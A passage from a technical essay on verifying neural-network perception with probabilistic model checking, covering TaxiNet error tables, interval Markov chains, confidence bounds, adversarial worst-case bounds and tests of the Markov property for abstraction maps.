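The table also shows how an average can hide large differences between states. A high-level model that always reports the true heading disagrees with TaxiNet on 30% of all images, but on only 4% of those with a left heading and 48% of those with a right heading. The table also records which mistake the network makes, which affects how the controller responds.

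Păsăreanu and colleagues also used information from inside the network. They used a decision-tree method to find rules about neuron values in TaxiNet's last three hidden layers that predict a large error. The system discards any image that matches a rule and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejected images in a row. Rejecting 1,983 of the 11,108 images raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%, and PRISM calculated lower failure probabilities for the system with these rules.

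This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to model-checking an interpretability result. But the rules are correlations between neuron values and errors, and nobody tested them with interventions. The Markov model also assumes that each new image passes the check with probability 82.1%, whether or not the previous one passed. Images taken moments apart from the same spot probably share lighting and shadows, so long runs of rejected images may be more common than the model predicts.

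### What zero observations mean

The probabilities in the table are estimates from a finite sample. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a program that derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown transition probabilities, then finds the formula's smallest and largest values given the data. The formula grows quickly with the number of steps, and FACT could not handle more than four steps within two hours.

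To get even that far, they removed every transition they had never observed. For one property over three steps, FACT took 6 seconds without these transitions and 141 seconds with them.

TaxiNet did not output a right heading for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading. By the rule for tests without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence only that the true probability of this error is below about 0.14%.

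The difference can matter a lot for a single step. Suppose the plane is slightly left of the center line and heading left. If TaxiNet reports a right heading, the controller will usually turn further left, which exceeds the angle limit. In the published model, such a turn has a probability of 0.004%. Allowing a 0.14% chance of the unobserved mistake raises this to about 0.09%, more than 20 times as high.

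The effect on the whole system is small here because TaxiNet makes so many other mistakes. It adds about 0.01 percentage points to the 1% probability of a heading failure in the first two moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues also found very little difference in the one case where they could compute the interval both ways. But for a more accurate network, unobserved mistakes could account for most of the risk. If a network made no mistakes on the test images, dropping unobserved transitions would mean assuming that it never makes any.

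### Interval Markov chains

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. To find the highest possible failure probability, the model checker uses the same backward calculation as before, but at each step it picks the values in these ranges that make failure most likely while still adding up to 1.

For example, suppose a state has three possible next states:

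| Next state | Range of transition probability | Failure probability from there |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0 to 0.003 | 1 |
| Warning | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Safe | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.01 |

The lower limits add up to 0.97, which leaves 0.03 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.003 goes to the failed state and the other 0.027 to the warning state. The failure probability is then 0.003 × 1 + 0.057 × 0.20 + 0.94 × 0.01, or 2.4%. In the best case, all 0.03 goes to the safe state, and the failure probability is 1.6%.

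This takes little more work than checking an ordinary Markov chain, whereas FACT has to optimize over one large formula. But the resulting interval is wider, because the calculation allows the probabilities to change each time the chain visits a state, although the real ones stay the same.

*What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual way to get the ranges from data. The engineer divides δ equally among the transitions, computes a confidence interval for each, and solves the resulting interval model. By the union bound, the intervals are all correct at once with probability at least 1−δ. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 entries, so at δ = 0.05 each entry gets an error probability of about 0.15%. This raises the upper limit for the unobserved heading mistake from 0.14% to 0.31% and widens the interval around the 67.5% entry from about ±1.1 to ±1.8 percentage points.

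The error probability has to be divided by the number of transitions. As printed, the formula in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) divides the width of the interval instead. This would make the intervals narrower as the model grows, when they should become wider.

Some algorithms for interval models require each transition's probability range either to be exactly zero or to have a lower limit above zero, because they rely on a fixed set of possible transitions. A transition with no observations has a range that starts at zero but extends above it, so it fits neither case. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* raises the lower limit to a tiny positive number. This hardly changes the result over a fixed number of steps, and it keeps the upper limit, which would be lost if the engineer dropped the transition.

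The final result has the form "with confidence 1−δ, the failure probability lies between a and b". As with a certificate, the confidence refers to the data already collected, while the failure probability refers to future runs of the system.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. They compute an exact binomial interval for each entry in a perception table and combine the intervals with a union bound. The shield permits an action only if it is safe with probability at least β for every table within those intervals. In their finite models, where a safe action always keeps the system in the safe region, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. At β = 0.95, the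 strictest setting they tried, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps of TaxiNet is only 36%.

### When one state covers many situations

A confidence interval for a state describes the average over all the situations in that state. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle, and groups the distance to the obstacle into ranges. In the simulated version, the detection probability falls from 56% at 32.5 meters to 44% at 37.5 meters, the two ends of one range. With enough data, the confidence interval for that range narrows around 50% and excludes the true probability at both ends.

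They therefore widened each interval by an estimate of how much the detection probability varies within the range, which is about 12 percentage points in this example. Wider ranges need a larger correction, but narrower ones contain fewer data points and so have wider confidence intervals. The proof assumes that the estimate, which comes from a fitted logistic curve, is at least as large as the true variation. They didn't prove this but report that it largely held in their experiments.

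Another test of the method used the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. The car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs, so its true probability of staying safe was between about 30% and 38%. The safety interval from the full method contained this whole range for every width of distance range tested. Without the extra widening, the method worked only for narrow distance ranges, and results from models built from point estimates never contained the measured safety probability.

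The 181,000 perception measurements came from only 500 drives, about 362 per drive. The binomial intervals assume that measurements are independent, but these are not, because successive images from one drive are similar. The extra widening may have compensated for this in the experiment, but the stated confidence level doesn't strictly follow.

Averaging over different conditions can be even more misleading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. In bright light, when the plane was on the center line and heading straight, TaxiNet got both right 964 times and wrongly reported a left heading 44 times. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621.

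Watson and colleagues built a separate table for each condition and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps. The table gives the worst case if the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting on the center line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
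| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The combined table makes a bright day look ten times as dangerous as it is and considerably understates the danger in the dark. It treats the lighting as redrawn at every step, although a plane that starts in the dark usually stays in the dark. These results are point estimates without confidence intervals, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large difference between bright and dark.

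### Letting an adversary choose after a disagreement

For an abstraction map, a model checker can take the ordinary transitions from the high-level model and use the certificate to bound the probability of departing from them. Suppose the high-level model moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, s′), and the real system departs from it with probability at most ε in every state. The certificate doesn't specify what happens after a departure, so we assume the worst case, in which the next state follows the high-level model with probability 1−ε and an adversary chooses it with probability ε.

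This is an interval Markov chain, in which the real probability of moving from s to s′ lies between

(1−ε)·P(s, s′) and (1−ε)·P(s, s′) + ε.

An adversary who wants the system to fail will choose the failed state at the first opportunity. If the high-level model fails within k steps with probability p, the real system therefore fails with probability at most

1 − (1−ε)ᵏ·(1−p).

An adversary who wants to prevent failure can reduce the probability to no less than (1−ε)ᵏ·p.

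Take a model with 15 states, like TaxiNet's, and suppose we want ε = 0.003 in every state with an overall δ of 0.05. Each state gets an error probability of 0.05/15, or 0.33%. The number of tests without a failure that each state needs is

ln(300)/(−ln(0.997)) ≈ 1,899,

which makes 28,485 tests in all. Over 20 steps, the adversary can add up to 1 − 0.997²⁰, or 5.8%, to the failure probability. If the model checker finds that the high-level model fails with probability 2%, the real failure probability lies between 1.9% and 7.7%, with 95% confidence.

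Reducing the added risk to 0.1% over 20 steps would require an ε of about 0.00005 in each state, and about 1.7 million tests without a failure.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use a similar worst-case assumption for small transformers. Their states are the model's partial outputs, and the transition probabilities are its own token probabilities. To keep the chain small, they remove tokens below 0.5% probability, along with very unlikely or very long outputs. For the upper bound, they assume all the removed probability would have satisfied the property, except for outputs that already break the format rules.

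The method reads the token probabilities directly from the model, so its interval holds with certainty, not just with confidence 1−δ. It was applied to a GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. One version of the model gave the right answer for every test part when it always chose the most likely token, but more than 9% of its probability went to other outputs, which random sampling could produce. The method doesn't use the model's internal variables, so it provides no evidence about an abstraction map.

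### A weaker adversary and clustered errors

An adversary who can move the plane straight off the taxiway is stronger than necessary. If we know the controller's rules and how the plane moves, a wrong estimate from the network can only lead to a wrong steering command. We can let the adversary choose the command and calculate the plane's movement as usual.

Take the published controller and a high-level model that always reports the true position and heading. A plane on the center line can't fail after a single wrong command. It needs a second one before it recovers, which takes three moves. At ε = 0.003, the probability of failure within 20 steps is then at most about 0.03% instead of 5.8%. (TaxiNet itself makes far too many mistakes to earn such a certificate.)

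The smaller figure depends on the assumption that disagreements are no more likely after an earlier one. Suppose that in 0.3% of runs the camera lens is iced over and the network makes the worst possible mistake at every step, while in all other runs it makes none. The disagreement rate in every state is 0.3%, so all 15 certificates are correct. Yet 0.3% of runs end in failure, about ten times the calculated limit.

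The larger bound is more robust because it doesn't require independent steps. The sum of the risks at each step still limits the probability of any disagreement in 20 steps to 6%. An engineer who wants to use the 0.03% figure needs evidence that errors don't cluster, or a high-level model that includes the condition of the lens as a variable.

### What interchange intervention accuracy leaves out

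IIA is usually averaged over all tests, but the adversarial construction needs a bound for each state, which requires enough examples of the rare ones. Only 398 of the TaxiNet images show a plane far to the left of the center line. Even if a network got all of them right, the upper bound on its error rate for that state would be 1.4% at the confidence level used above, not 0.3%.

A second problem is that the high-level model's states are values of its variables, while IIA compares only outputs. The TaxiNet researchers knew the plane's true position in every test image, so they knew which state the system was in. With an abstraction map, the engineer has to decode the state, so the decoder needs its own error bound. If the decoder returns "on the center line" when the plane is far to the right, the test counts toward the wrong state and the model checker applies the wrong label.

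IIA also provides no evidence that the high-level variables form a Markov chain. A model checker assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The TaxiNet tables relied on this assumption until Watson and colleagues separated bright from dark images. IIA usually tests one pass through the network at a time, so it can't show whether earlier steps also affect the next state.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this assumption in small transformers trained on sequences from a process with four hidden states. It grouped the activations into four clusters, treated each as a state, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true ones. The table gives the average KL divergence between the recovered and true transition probabilities, so lower is better.

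| How clearly the sequence reveals the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the sequence barely revealed the hidden state, the recovered transitions were no better than those from shuffled states. In the clearest case, they were much better, but an untrained network did almost as well, so training may have contributed little.

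X also checked whether the recovered states had the Markov property. In the clearest case, knowing the present state improved predictions of the next one by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the previous state improved them by another 0.011. In an exact Markov chain, the previous state would add nothing, so the recovered chain was only a good approximation. These were two-layer networks, and X gave the clustering method the correct number of states, so a large language model would probably be harder to describe this way.

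An engineer can run similar tests on any proposed chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to records of language-model agents' actions, requires a test of how many earlier states affect the next one and a check of how well the fitted chain matches the data. Passing these tests doesn't prove the Markov property, since a small sample may not reveal a weak dependence on the past.

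Finally, an IIA test draws its inputs from a fixed distribution, whereas in a closed loop the network's decisions affect its later inputs. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from real use. A new controller may visit some states more often, which changes an average such as IIA but not the error rate within each state. It can also break the exchangeability that conformal bounds require. A change in conditions such as lighting alters the error rates within states. Separate bounds for each state protect against the first kind of change but not, in general, against the second.

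For ordinary operation, the engineer also needs the disagreement rate on runs without swaps, which IIA doesn't measure.

For a system like TaxiNet, a model checker therefore has little use for an abstraction map, because a table of the network's mistakes provides the probabilities without access to its activations. A map could be more useful when the relevant state isn't visible from outside, such as a variable that a language model carries from one token to the next. A map would also be needed to predict the effect of changing such a variable, and the transition probabilities would then need to be estimated from runs that include the change.
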